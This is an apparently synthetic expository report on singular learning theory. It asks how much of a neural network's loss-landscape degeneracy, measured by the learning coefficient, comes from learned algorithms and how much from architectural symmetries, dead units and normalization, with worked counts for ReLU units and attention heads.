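# Loss-landscape degeneracy that does not come from what a neural network has learned

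## What is loss-landscape degeneracy, and why do people read structure from it?

Loss-landscape degeneracy is the freedom to change a neural network's weights, near some solution, while the loss stays the same or almost the same. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and the loss is a single number that measures how badly its outputs fit the data. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Nearly every neural network has some degeneracy. For example, a hidden ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If you double all the weights that feed the unit, including the bias, and halve the weights that carry its output onward, the network still computes exactly the same function.

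Singular learning theory describes this freedom mathematically. It is a theory of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed with his students and collaborators over more than two decades. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ, which is lower where the loss landscape is more degenerate. More recently, a group of AI researchers has proposed using the same geometry to infer which algorithm a network has learned. They expect a simple internal mechanism to leave more weights unconstrained than a complicated one. But weights can also be unconstrained for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism.

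### The loss as a landscape

A network's weights form a list w of d numbers, so each setting of the network is a point in d-dimensional space. The population loss L(w) is the average loss over the whole data distribution, and the training loss Lₙ(w) is the average over the n collected examples. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines both as negative log likelihoods, which covers mean squared error and the cross-entropy loss of language models. This section concerns the geometry of L. If L(w) is the height above the point w, points at the same height form a level set, and the lowest level set contains all the best solutions.

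In ordinary linear regression, the best solution is a single point and the level sets of the loss around it are ellipses. Statisticians call such a model regular, which means that different weight settings always give different output distributions and that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the output distribution changes as the weights move, has no zero eigenvalue at any weight setting. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks fail both. The weight settings with the lowest loss in a network typically form a curve, a higher-dimensional surface, or several surfaces that cross. A direction along which the loss does not change at all is called a flat direction. Watanabe writes on his web page *singular learning theory* that most eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix are zero in deep learning, so neural networks are far from regular.

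Degeneracy includes both flat directions and directions along which the loss rises, but far more slowly than a parabola would. A useful measure has to count the second kind as partly degenerate.

### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Lau and colleagues start from a solution w* and a small ball around it in which no point has a lower loss. Pick a tolerance ε and collect every weight setting in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε goes to zero the volume shrinks too, and Watanabe found the general form in which it does so:

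V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. When it is computed in a neighbourhood of one solution, as here, it is called the local learning coefficient (LLC). Watanabe's original quantity is global, computed over the entire weight space around the global minimum. Each time an already small tolerance ε is halved, specifying a point in the low-loss set takes about λ more bits.

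The simplest cases of degeneracy can be understood with school geometry. Daniel Murfet, one of the mathematicians who brought singular learning theory to deep learning, describes the first two in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a podcast interview with Filan.

Suppose there are ten weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀². The settings with loss below ε form a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε. Its volume V(ε) is proportional to the tenth power of the radius, (√ε)¹⁰ = ε⁵, so λ = 5. Without degeneracy, λ is always half the number of weights, d/2, which we call the nominal value.

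If the loss on the same ten weights is instead the sum of only eight squares, w₁² + … + w₈², the last two weights have no effect. The low-loss set is then an eight-dimensional ball of radius √ε, multiplied by the area that w₉ and w₁₀ can cover within the ball around the solution. That area does not depend on ε, so V(ε) scales as (√ε)⁸ = ε⁴ and λ = 4. Each flat direction lowers λ by one half from its nominal value of 5.

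The last case has one weight and the loss w⁴. The loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4). So λ = 1/4, halfway between the values for a parabola (1/2) and for a weight that doesn't affect the loss (0).

The w⁴ case shows how λ differs from the measure most people would try first, the rank of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward like a parabola. Half the rank equals λ in the first two examples, giving 5 and 4. For w⁴, the second derivative is 12w², which is zero at the solution, so the rank is 0, the same as for an idle weight. But the weight does affect the loss. At a tolerance of 1/10,000, the quadratic loss w² leaves an interval of length 0.02, the quartic loss w⁴ leaves one of length 0.2, and an idle weight confined between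 −1 and 1 keeps its full interval of length 2. λ captures this difference because it is defined by how the volume within the tolerance shrinks as the tolerance tightens, without using derivatives.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, express this as a counting rule in which an ordinary constrained direction adds 1/2 to λ, a direction along which the loss rises only as u⁴ adds 1/4, and an unused direction adds 0. They also prove that the Hessian is enough to determine λ when the derivative of the network's responses with respect to its weights has constant rank near the solution, in which case λ is exactly half that rank. The flat directions then form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically away from it, so a finer measure would reveal no additional degeneracy.

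This condition fails where surfaces cross. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of the loss a²b² on a square. It is zero on both axes, which cross at the origin, and the region with loss below ε has area of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε). So λ = 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2, because the crossing produces the extra logarithm. The Hessian at the origin is zero. Lau and colleagues give the example w₁²w₂⁴, which has λ = 1/4 at the origin.

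| Loss near the solution | Weights | Nominal value | Half the Hessian rank | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + … + w₁₀² | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| w₁² + … + w₈² | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| (u + v)² | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a²b², at the origin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴, at the origin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

The last row also shows that two solutions can be equally good but differ in degeneracy, even in a very small model. Every point on either axis has zero loss, but near (0, 1) the loss behaves like w₁², so λ = 1/2, while near (1, 0) it behaves like w₂⁴, so λ = 1/4.

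Lau and colleagues note that λ, unlike d/2, depends on the data distribution, so it is not a property of the weights alone. Calculating λ exactly is feasible only for small models. For larger ones, researchers sample weight settings near the solution and infer λ from how much the loss rises. The resulting LLC estimate has its own errors.

### The trade-off between loss and λ

The learning coefficient matters to statisticians because it controls which solutions a Bayesian learner ends up with. Such a learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all weight settings, and after n examples holds an updated distribution, the posterior. The free energy Fₙ of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the prior-weighted likelihood in that region, so a region with low free energy holds a lot of posterior probability. For a neighbourhood of a solution w*, and for large n,

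Fₙ ≈ n · Lₙ(w*) + λ(w*) · log n

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the data, and the second penalizes low-loss regions that occupy little volume. A rough argument shows where the second term comes from. After n examples, the posterior no longer distinguishes between weight settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, so the term depends on the volume of the low-loss set at tolerance ε = 1/n. That volume is about n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

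If solution A has λ = 5, solution B has λ = 4, and A's loss is lower by 0.01 per example, then after n examples A's advantage in log posterior odds is 0.01n and B's is log n. The posterior therefore favours B, the more degenerate solution, below roughly 650 examples and A above that. If the losses are equal, the odds in favour of B grow in proportion to n, and in general as n raised to the difference in λ. Levine gives the companion result for prediction, that when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the Bayesian learner's expected error on fresh data is about λ/n. In this technical sense, a solution with low λ is simple.

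All of this is about Bayesian learning. People train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps to reduce the loss on random batches of data, and no known theorem extends the formula to this process. Levine lists the link between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent as an open problem. Murfet told Filan that going from one to the other is not currently rigorously justified, and that it is sensible to treat it as a prediction and test it.

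### The correspondence claim

Watanabe connected singularities with structure well before anyone applied the theory to large networks. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), he observes that a statistical model "devised so that it extracts hidden structure from a random phenomenon" naturally becomes singular. His examples are models with hierarchical layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules. His point concerns kinds of model, so on this account a neural network architecture is singular whatever a particular training run produces.

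The newer, considerably stronger claim is about individual trained networks. In the same interview, Murfet first sets aside generic symmetries such as the ReLU rescaling described above, which the architecture guarantees at every weight setting and which he calls boring. He is interested in the fact that "different kinds of solutions have different kinds of degeneracy", which he takes to reflect qualitatively different ways of modelling the data. Proponents call the resulting hypothesis *structural Bayesianism*. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) presents it as the hypothesis that the internal computational structure of Turing machines, and potentially of neural networks, is encoded in the geometry of the loss and may be discoverable from data. In the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Jesse Hoogland described it as the idea that the shape of the loss around a trained network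 mirrors the algorithms the network has learned, and he likened the learning coefficient to the length of a program.

This report uses "correspondence claim" for the view that the internal structure of a trained network corresponds to the singular geometry of its loss landscape. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, including Murfet, 2026) gives the most recent formulation, that the "internal structure of a learned parameter is implicitly encoded in the loss near ...". Interpretability, the effort to work out what goes on inside trained networks, then becomes the task of decoding that structure from the loss. Stronger versions of the claim hold that more of the structure can be recovered.

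Loss-landscape degeneracy matters for AI safety because two networks can behave identically on every training example but differently once deployed, having reached the same answers by different mechanisms. No test drawn from the training distribution will distinguish them, but the geometry of the loss might, if it differs between mechanisms. *Patterning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the local learning coefficient (λ) "determines which algorithm the posterior favors among equal-loss alternatives". Taken literally, this needs a qualification, because λ describes a region of weight space and several regions may run the same algorithm.

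There is some evidence that local geometry carries structural information. Snikkers and colleagues studied 38,019 small automata, machines that read a string once from left to right and accept or reject it. All of them solve the same task on a fixed set of test strings, so they all have zero loss. Some send accepted and rejected strings through separate sets of intermediate states, and others let them share states. The researchers measured how each part of a machine, under small random changes to its transition rules, responds when one input gets slightly more weight in the data. They proved that if the paths are separate, certain blocks of the resulting table of responses have rank at most 2. In their collection the converse also held, so the table alone was enough to identify the machines with separate paths.

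The evidence is less clear for a real language model, because nobody knows its internal structure in advance. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of measurement to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and found 510 interpretable clusters of text patterns, including sentence openings, variable names in mathematics and brackets in function calls. Half of the clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder, a separate interpretability tool, had found in Pythia-70M, a model of the same family with five times as many weights. But both studies used whole tables of responses, so neither is direct evidence about what one can infer from λ, a single number.

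### Two networks with equal loss

Suppose two networks share an architecture and a loss, but one has a clearly lower λ. Someone who accepts the correspondence claim will suspect that they run different algorithms, and that the one with the lower λ runs the simpler one. This may well be right, but λ could also differ if both networks ran the same algorithm on the same number of working units, with the remaining units each making a small contribution in one network and being dead in the other. A dead unit outputs zero on every input in the data distribution, so the weights leading out of it can take any value without effect. This gives the network with dead units extra flat directions and a lower λ.

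In his talk, Hoogland used a dead ReLU neuron to support the claim. He argued that whether to use a given neuron is part of the structure the model has learned, and that here the structure visibly shows up as increased degeneracy. He has a point, since the number of units a solution occupies is a fact about the network's insides, and λ is sensitive to it. But telling a trustworthy mechanism from an untrustworthy one depends on how those units compute the answer, which is a different fact. Ji and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the programme, concede that geometric measurements alone cannot identify the computation that a change in geometry reflects.

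We can call degeneracy "learned" when the learned algorithm causes it and "trivial" when it has any other cause, such as generic symmetries, dead units, capacity the task doesn't need, or parameter directions that the data happen not to constrain. "Trivial" describes only the cause. Trivial degeneracy is as real as learned degeneracy, enters the free energy in the same way, and may be informative about something other than the algorithm.

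When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, most runs ended with a training loss close to zero, but their LLC estimates still differed. The estimates were lower for runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, and those runs also did better on test images. The LLC estimate therefore reflects some difference between the networks that the training loss does not. But the estimate alone can't show whether the networks with lower values had found a simpler way to classify photographs or were classifying them the same way with more of the network unused.

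Levine poses an open problem that has to allow for the same possibility. It concerns a network with one hidden layer that adds two numbers modulo an odd integer p. Each hidden neuron has two lookup tables, one for each input. It adds the two entries it looks up, squares the sum and passes on a multiple of the result. In some exact solutions, each contributing neuron carries a single Fourier frequency, which is the algorithm researchers have found in trained networks on this task. The problem is to prove or refute that, near one of these solutions, every exact solution with the smallest λ has this form. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine neurons. A proof would give an example of low λ forcing a readable mechanism. But the statement has to exempt neurons whose contribution is identically zero, because if a neuron's output weights are all zero, its lookup tables can hold any numbers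 and the fit remains exact.

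## Which degeneracy does the architecture guarantee before training?

The generic symmetries of a neural network's architecture fix some of its degeneracy before training. A continuous symmetry lets the weights move along a curve without changing the loss, and each independent curve of this kind normally lowers λ by one half. A discrete symmetry, such as swapping two hidden units, leaves λ unchanged. Counting the continuous symmetries therefore gives a baseline, the value of λ at a typical weight setting of the architecture. If a trained network's λ equals this baseline, the architecture alone accounts for that value.

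### Rescaling a ReLU unit

The rescaling of a ReLU unit works with any positive factor, not only 2. Write w for the incoming weights, including the bias, and v for the outgoing weights, so that the unit contributes v · ReLU(w·x) to the next layer. For every positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), and so

(v/c) · ReLU(cw·x) = v · ReLU(w·x)

Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights w (including its bias) by c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights v by c leaves the network's output unchanged. As c varies, the weights trace a curve of constant loss, whose direction at c = 1 is (w, −v). Each hidden unit has its own factor c, so a network with m hidden ReLU units has m flat directions of this kind.

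Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, derive the same result for any activation function σ with σ(cz) = c^p · σ(z). The rescaling multiplies the incoming weights by c and divides the outgoing weights by c^p. ReLU has p = 1, and an activation that squares its input has p = 2. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, lacks this property, so its units have no rescaling symmetry. Units in the SwiGLU blocks of Llama-style language models do have one, because each unit multiplies a linear signal by a gate. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying the weights behind the linear signal by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c leaves the gate unchanged and preserves the unit's output.

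These flat directions are curved, which affects how λ is calculated. Take one input, which is always positive, and one ReLU unit with a positive incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v. If the ideal product of the two weights is 6, the loss is (vw − 6)², up to a constant factor, and it is zero everywhere on the curve vw = 6. In the coordinates z = vw and position along the curve, the loss is (z − 6)², which gives λ = 1/2. This change of coordinates is allowed because λ at an interior point is the same under any smooth, invertible change that can be expressed in power series. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) lists this among the standard facts that the theorem discussed below relies on. Measuring the loss along a straight line would give the wrong λ, because the line leaves the curve. At v = 2 and w = 3, the tangent line is (2 − 2t, 3 +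 3t), where the product is 6(1 − t²) and the loss is 36t⁴. The flat direction would then look quartic and seem to add 1/4 to λ.

The Hessian does change along the curve. Its one non-zero eigenvalue is 2(v² + w²), which is 26 at (2, 3) and about 7,200 at (0.1, 60), although both networks compute the same function and both have λ = 1/2. Huang and Deng (2026), in the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, make the general point that rescaling can change the curvature of a ReLU network arbitrarily without changing its output. The Hessian has rank 1 everywhere on the curve, so counting its zero eigenvalues is safer than comparing the sizes of the non-zero ones.

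### Why permutations leave λ unchanged

You can also exchange two hidden units, along with all their weights, without changing the function. A layer of 20 units has 20! orderings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so each solution has that many copies. These copies don't affect λ, because each has a low-loss region of the same shape. If there are N copies, the total volume is N · V(ε), which multiplies the constant in front of ε^λ by N and leaves the exponent unchanged. The local learning coefficient is also unaffected, since a small ball around one solution usually contains no other copy. Dong and Cheng explain that the permutation group is discrete, so it adds no direction in which the weights can begin to move.

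The copies lower the free energy of the whole weight space by log N, which is about 42 for 20 units and does not depend on the number of examples n. A single flat direction lowers it by ½ log n, which is only about 7 at a million examples but keeps growing with n. The coefficient of log n, λ, therefore depends on flat directions but not on copies.

The same argument applies to every finite symmetry. With the activation tanh, for instance, you can flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, so each unit doubles the number of copies of a solution. Reordering the heads of an attention layer has no effect on λ either, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes it as only a relabelling. Huang and Deng attribute the cluster of zero eigenvalues in the Hessian to both rescaling and permutation symmetries, but only continuous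 symmetries such as rescaling can produce a zero eigenvalue at a typical solution. Copies affect local degeneracy only where they meet, for example when two units have identical incoming weights, and the extra degeneracy there comes from the redundancy of the units.

### Attention heads

Language models of the transformer type have a larger continuous symmetry in their attention layers. An attention head works on a list of vectors, one for each token of text, and each vector has E components. The head multiplies every vector by a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, which both have D rows and E columns, where D is the width of the head. The score between tokens x and y is the inner product of x's query with y's key:

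score(x, y) = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

The scores depend on the two matrices only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. Now take any invertible D-by-D matrix S, replace W_Q by S·W_Q, and replace W_K by (Sᵀ)⁻¹·W_K. The two insertions cancel in the product, so every score stays the same. S has D² entries, and near the identity matrix you can vary each of them independently. If W_Q has full rank D, different choices of S give different weights, so the head has D² flat directions. (If the matrices lose rank, S sweeps out fewer directions, while other degeneracy appears.)

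Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, confirms the count in another way. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is an E-by-E matrix of rank at most D, and an orthogonal factorization shows that such a matrix has 2DE − D² degrees of freedom. The two factors have 2DE weights, so D² are surplus. For E = 768 and D = 64, the head uses 98,304 weights for a product with 94,208 degrees of freedom.

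The same thing happens on the output side. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head uses them to average the vectors W_V y, where W_V is the value matrix. An output matrix W_O then maps the average back to E components. The result depends only on the product W_O W_V, so multiplying W_V on the left by a second invertible matrix and W_O on the right by its inverse changes nothing, which adds another D² flat directions.

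Published counts of the query-key degeneracy differ. *Toward Manifest Relationality* divides out only rotations and reflections, which would give 2,016 directions for a head of width 64. Morrow's derivation shows that any invertible matrix leaves the head's output unchanged, so the full count is 64² = 4,096.

With H heads of width D = E/H, an attention layer has 4E² weights and 2HD² = 2E²/H flat directions. The flat fraction is 1/(2H), which is half for a single head and one in 24 for twelve heads. Morrow argues that having more heads is therefore an advantage, because a larger fraction of the weights has an independent effect. This is separate from the usual explanation for the advantage of multi-head attention, that different heads can attend to different things.

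Biases and two common design changes alter the count:

- Query and key biases transform along with their matrices, so they leave the D² directions intact. The key bias is also idle in its own right. It adds the same amount to all the scores that one query competes over, and the softmax ignores a common shift. This gives D more flat directions per head. A value bias adds a constant to the head's output, which the layer's output bias can cancel, for another D.
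- Many recent models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating its query and key. The D components form D/2 planes, and each plane rotates at its own speed. The matrix S survives only if it commutes with all these rotations. Within a plane, the matrices that commute with a rotation are themselves rotations combined with a scaling, which have two free numbers, so D² falls to 2 · D/2 = D. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives this for distinct rotation speeds and notes that coinciding speeds leave a larger group. The value-output side keeps all its D² directions, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) gives a theorem that these groups, together with permutations of heads, fully characterize the symmetry of attention with RoPE.
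- In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. A change to the shared matrix then requires a matching change in every head of the group, so the flat directions come once per group.

### The count for a transformer with 144 heads

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with about 124 million weights, has 12 layers of 12 heads, each of width 64. It uses 768-component vectors and no RoPE. Each head has 2 × 64² = 8,192 flat directions, so the 144 heads have 1,179,648, which lower λ by 589,824. The key and value biases add 144 × 2 × 64 = 18,432 flat directions. With RoPE, each head would have 4,096 + 64 = 4,160 flat directions, or 599,040 in all, about half as many as without it.

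Every typical weight setting of the architecture has the same symmetry directions, so their effect on λ cancels when you compare two trained copies of the same model. Without this cancellation, a λ difference of 589,824 between two solutions would make their free energies very different. The effect does matter when you compare a model's λ with its nominal value, or compare models with different numbers of heads.

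The effect is small relative to the size of the model, about 1 per cent of the nominal value of 62 million. Morrow estimates from the symmetry count that roughly 90 per cent of the weights in a typical multi-head attention network have a meaningful effect, whereas experiments on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns small subnetworks that train as well as the full network, suggest something like 10 to 20 per cent. The figures measure different things, because pruning a weight is not the same as moving along a flat direction. Still, if large trained networks are as redundant as those experiments suggest, generic symmetries of attention explain only a small part of that redundancy.

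### Normalization and scale invariance

Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which divide a set of activations by a measure of their size. If the output of a weight matrix W goes directly into a normalization layer, multiplying W by any positive number c multiplies the activations by c, and the division cancels c. The loss L therefore satisfies L(cW) = L(W).

Differentiating both sides of this equation with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives W · ∇L(W) = 0, so the gradient is always orthogonal to the weights. Differentiating with respect to W gives c∇L(cW) = ∇L(W), so the gradient at cW is 1/c times the gradient at W. Differentiating again with respect to W gives c²H(cW) = H(W), where H is the Hessian, so all the curvatures scale as 1/c².

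A pair of weights (x, y) with the loss y²/(x² + y²) shows the effect. The loss depends only on the angle of the pair, and every point with y = 0 is a solution except the origin, where the loss is undefined. The second derivative in the y direction is 2 at (1, 0) and 0.02 at (10, 0), so the second solution is a hundred times flatter by a Hessian-based measure, even though both solutions compute the same function and have the same λ. Near both points, the loss is constant along the x axis and rises quadratically in the y direction, so λ is 1/2, compared with a nominal value of 1.

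Multiplying W by c maps the neighbourhood of W onto the neighbourhood of cW without changing the loss at any point. If W has k entries, this multiplies all volumes by c^k, so the low-loss volume at cW is c^k times the volume at W at every tolerance. A constant factor does not change the exponent, so λ is the same at W and cW. Each group of weights with its own scale invariance contributes one flat direction, which lowers λ by one half.

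Which weights form a group depends on the kind of normalization. Batch normalization standardizes each unit separately over the data, so each unit's incoming weights form their own group. It also subtracts the unit's mean, so the unit's bias has no effect. Layer normalization and its variant RMSNorm rescale all the components of a vector together, so a whole weight matrix and its biases form one group. Layer normalization also subtracts the vector's mean, which creates further degeneracy in the layers that take the vector as input. Many normalization layers end with a learned gain and shift for each component. Doubling both and halving the weights that multiply that component leaves the network's output unchanged. This gives one more flat direction per component, or 768 for each normalization layer in front of a block of the transformer above.

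Scale invariance also affects where training ends up. An ordinary gradient step is orthogonal to W, so it always makes W longer. Li (2026), in the preliminary report *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, derives how fast W grows with exact scale invariance and a fixed learning rate. Its length grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of steps under stochastic gradient descent, and roughly as the square root under Muon, an optimizer that discards the size of the gradient and keeps only its directions. Two training runs could therefore finish with the same function at different scales, and so with different Hessians, only because they used different optimizers.

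### What breaks exact scale invariance

Real networks only approximate L(cW) = L(W), and Li calls exact invariance a strong idealization. Li tested it on a small language model by checking the prediction that weights and gradient are orthogonal. The cosine between them, averaged over 24 weight matrices, was 0.0000 in one training run and −0.0003 in another, which fits the prediction. But the test is weak because the largest of these matrices have 589,824 entries, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.001 anyway.

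The scale invariance is inexact partly because programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This constant is usually written ε, but ε is the loss tolerance here, so we write δ. The layer divides by √(σ² + δ), where σ² is the variance of the activations, or their mean square in RMSNorm. If σ² is measured before the weights are scaled by c, the normalized output after scaling is 1/√(1 + δ/(c²σ²)) times what it would be with δ = 0. With σ² = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this factor is 0.999995 at c = 1, so the invariance is nearly exact. At c = 0.01 the factor is about 0.95, so the output is about 5% smaller.

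Any dependence on c can remove the flat direction, and because λ describes the limit of zero tolerance, the direction would then count as constrained. In practice this limit is very far away. Doubling the weights from c = 1 changes an output of size 1 by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is a squared error of about 10⁻¹¹. A Bayesian learner would need on the order of 10¹¹ examples to detect the difference. With batch normalization, the constant can leave the flat direction intact but curved, because σ² is a fixed number for each unit and the learned gain can compensate exactly.

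Residual connections have a larger effect. In a typical transformer, each block adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, and normalization acts on the whole stream. Scaling one block's output matrix changes the proportions of the mixture, which normalization can't undo. But if you multiply the token and position embeddings and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by the same c, the stream becomes c times as large at every layer, and each normalization removes the factor. This holds if the model normalizes the stream before each block and before the output, and has a separate matrix for producing the output scores. The matrices that write to the stream therefore share a single flat direction, whereas each matrix in a plain stack of normalized layers has its own.

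Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, changes the training objective but not the symmetries of the network's function. When a ReLU unit's incoming weights w are scaled by c and its outgoing weights v by 1/c, the penalty on them is proportional to c²|w|² + |v|²/c², which has a single minimum where the two weight vectors are equally long. For scale-invariant weights, the penalty has no minimum over c > 0 because it keeps falling as the weights shrink. Gradient steps are orthogonal to these weights and so lengthen them, while weight decay shortens them. Their length can settle where the two effects balance.

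Whether weight decay changes λ depends on whether the penalty is treated as part of the loss. If the loss includes a penalty of fixed strength per example, the loss rises quadratically along the ReLU rescaling curve, and λ regains the 1/2 that the symmetry had removed. In the Bayesian formulation, the penalty is instead a Gaussian prior, whose influence per example fades as 1/n. λ then stays the same, because λ at an interior solution does not depend on the prior as long as the prior density is smooth and positive there.

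### When is counting symmetries enough?

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the function the same | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or SwiGLU unit | Scale incoming weights by c, outgoing by 1/c | 1 per unit |
| Attention head of width D, full rank | Insert invertible matrices between query and key, and between value and output | 2D² |
| The same head with RoPE | As above, but the query-key matrix must commute with the rotations | D² + D |
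| Weights that feed a normalization layer | Scale the whole group by c | 1 per invariant group |
| Hidden units or heads | Reorder them | 0 |

These counts give only an upper bound on λ. If a network has p weights and its symmetries supply g independent flat directions, the loss near a solution depends on at most p − g coordinates. The loss can rise no faster than quadratically in each, so λ is at most (p − g)/2. λ may be lower, because there may be other flat directions or directions in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically.

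Graziani's *Note* proves that the bound is exact for a class of polynomial networks. These networks are fully connected, have no biases, and use the activation z^r for some whole number r. The only symmetries in the count are one rescaling per hidden unit and the permutations, so g is the number of hidden units. The theorem assumes that the data come from a function the network can represent, plus Gaussian noise, and that no smaller network of the same kind computes or approximates that function arbitrarily well. Graziani's condition on the solutions is that they are all "good". To see what this means, consider the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the network's function with respect to its weights. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small changes of the weights alter the function to first order. Symmetry directions never alter it, so the rank is at most p − g.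 A weight setting is good if the rank equals p − g, which means that every small change of weights that isn't a symmetry changes the function at first order. The theorem says that if all the real weight settings that compute the target function are good, then

λ = (p − g)/2

with multiplicity 1.

The proof uses the same constant-rank argument as Ji and colleagues, by which λ is half the rank wherever the rank is constant. Near a good weight setting, the rank stays at p − g. The condition must hold at every solution because the global λ is the smallest of the local values, so one exception could lower it. Graziani also proves a partial converse. Suppose a solution in the interior of the allowed region has no idle or duplicate units and all its weight matrices have full rank, but its Jacobian has rank r′ below p − g. Then λ is at most (p − g + r′)/4, which is below the baseline.

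An example from Graziani's earlier paper, *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2026), shows that λ can fail to distinguish two calculations of the same function even when the theorem applies. The network has two inputs x and y, two hidden layers of two squaring units each, and two outputs. It has 12 weights and 4 hidden units, so the baseline is (12 − 4)/2 = 4. The target outputs are (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². One way to compute them is to square x and y in the first layer, form x² + y² and x² − y², and square those in the second. Another is to square x + y and x − y in the first layer, combine the results into x² + y² and 2xy, and square those in the second. The second output is then (x² + y²)² − (2xy)², which equals (x² − y²)². No rescaling or reordering turns one network into the other. Graziani proves that, up to symmetry, there is only one more solution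 over the complex numbers, and that all three are good. So λ is 4, as for an ordinary function of this architecture, and the two real solutions have the same local λ.

General results on whether the weights are good exist only for special cases. In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove that if the degree r exceeds 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), the Jacobian of a polynomial network has rank below p − g exactly where some hidden unit is inactive or redundant. Here D is the largest layer width after the input and L is the number of weight matrices. For one hidden layer of 20 units and fewer than 20 outputs, the degree would have to exceed 3,420. Graziani covers degrees of 3 and above for networks with one hidden layer, if that layer has at least as many units as there are outputs and at most as many as there are inputs.

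### A network with 320 parameters

A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 20 ReLU units with biases, and 5 outputs without biases has 10 × 20 = 200 incoming weights, 20 biases and 20 × 5 = 100 outgoing weights. These 320 parameters give a nominal λ of 320/2 = 160. Each hidden unit has one rescaling direction, so 320 − 20 = 300 directions may affect the function, and the baseline is 300/2 = 150. The 20! orderings of the hidden units do not change this baseline.

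Graziani's theorem does not cover this network, because ReLU is not a polynomial and the units have biases. The rescaling argument alone guarantees that λ is at most 150 at a solution where every unit has some non-zero weight. It equals 150 only if there is no other redundancy. For networks with one hidden layer and a single output, Dong and Cheng require that no unit has vanishing incoming or outgoing weights and that no two units have incoming weights pointing in the same direction. The functions that the units compute, together with their first derivatives with respect to the weights, must also have no linear dependence beyond the one that rescaling produces. These conditions define a regular set of weights, on which the symmetries account for all the local degeneracy. Dong and Cheng don't prove that the weights of a trained ReLU network are in this set.

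## When does the degeneracy from a symmetry depend on the weights?

The symmetry counts in the previous section hold at typical weight settings. At special settings, some symmetries leave the weights unchanged, so the symmetry group supplies fewer flat directions than its dimension. Such settings usually have other degeneracy, which symmetry counts don't include. Both effects make the degeneracy depend on the weights, so two networks with the same architecture can have different amounts of it.

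### Orbits and stabilizers

The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that the symmetries can turn it into. Its stabilizer is the set of symmetries that leave it unchanged. Rotations of a plane around the origin are a simple example. They move a point at distance 1 around a circle, so its orbit has one dimension. The origin stays put under every rotation, so its orbit is a single point and its stabilizer is the whole group. In general,

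dimension of the orbit = dimension of the symmetry group − dimension of the stabilizer

A symmetry gives a flat direction only if it moves the weights along an orbit. Rescaling a ReLU unit by c moves its weights unless they are all zero, in which case every c leaves them fixed and the flat direction from rescaling disappears.

An attention head of width 1 that works on two-component vectors shows how this affects λ. It has two query weights a = (a₁, a₂) and two key weights b = (b₁, b₂), and its scores depend only on the four products aᵢbⱼ. If the ideal products are all zero, the loss is |a|²|b|², up to constant factors. At a = b = 0, λ is 1 and the multiplicity is 2, because the region where the loss is below ε, |a||b| < √ε, has volume of order ε · log(1/ε). Counting flat directions gives the wrong λ. The symmetry multiplies a by c and divides b by c, so it seems to provide one flat direction,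 and half of the remaining three weights is 3/2. But the symmetry doesn't move the weights at a = b = 0, so there is no flat direction to subtract there, and half of four weights is 2. The Hessian is zero at this point, so it doesn't give λ either.

### A teacher of low rank

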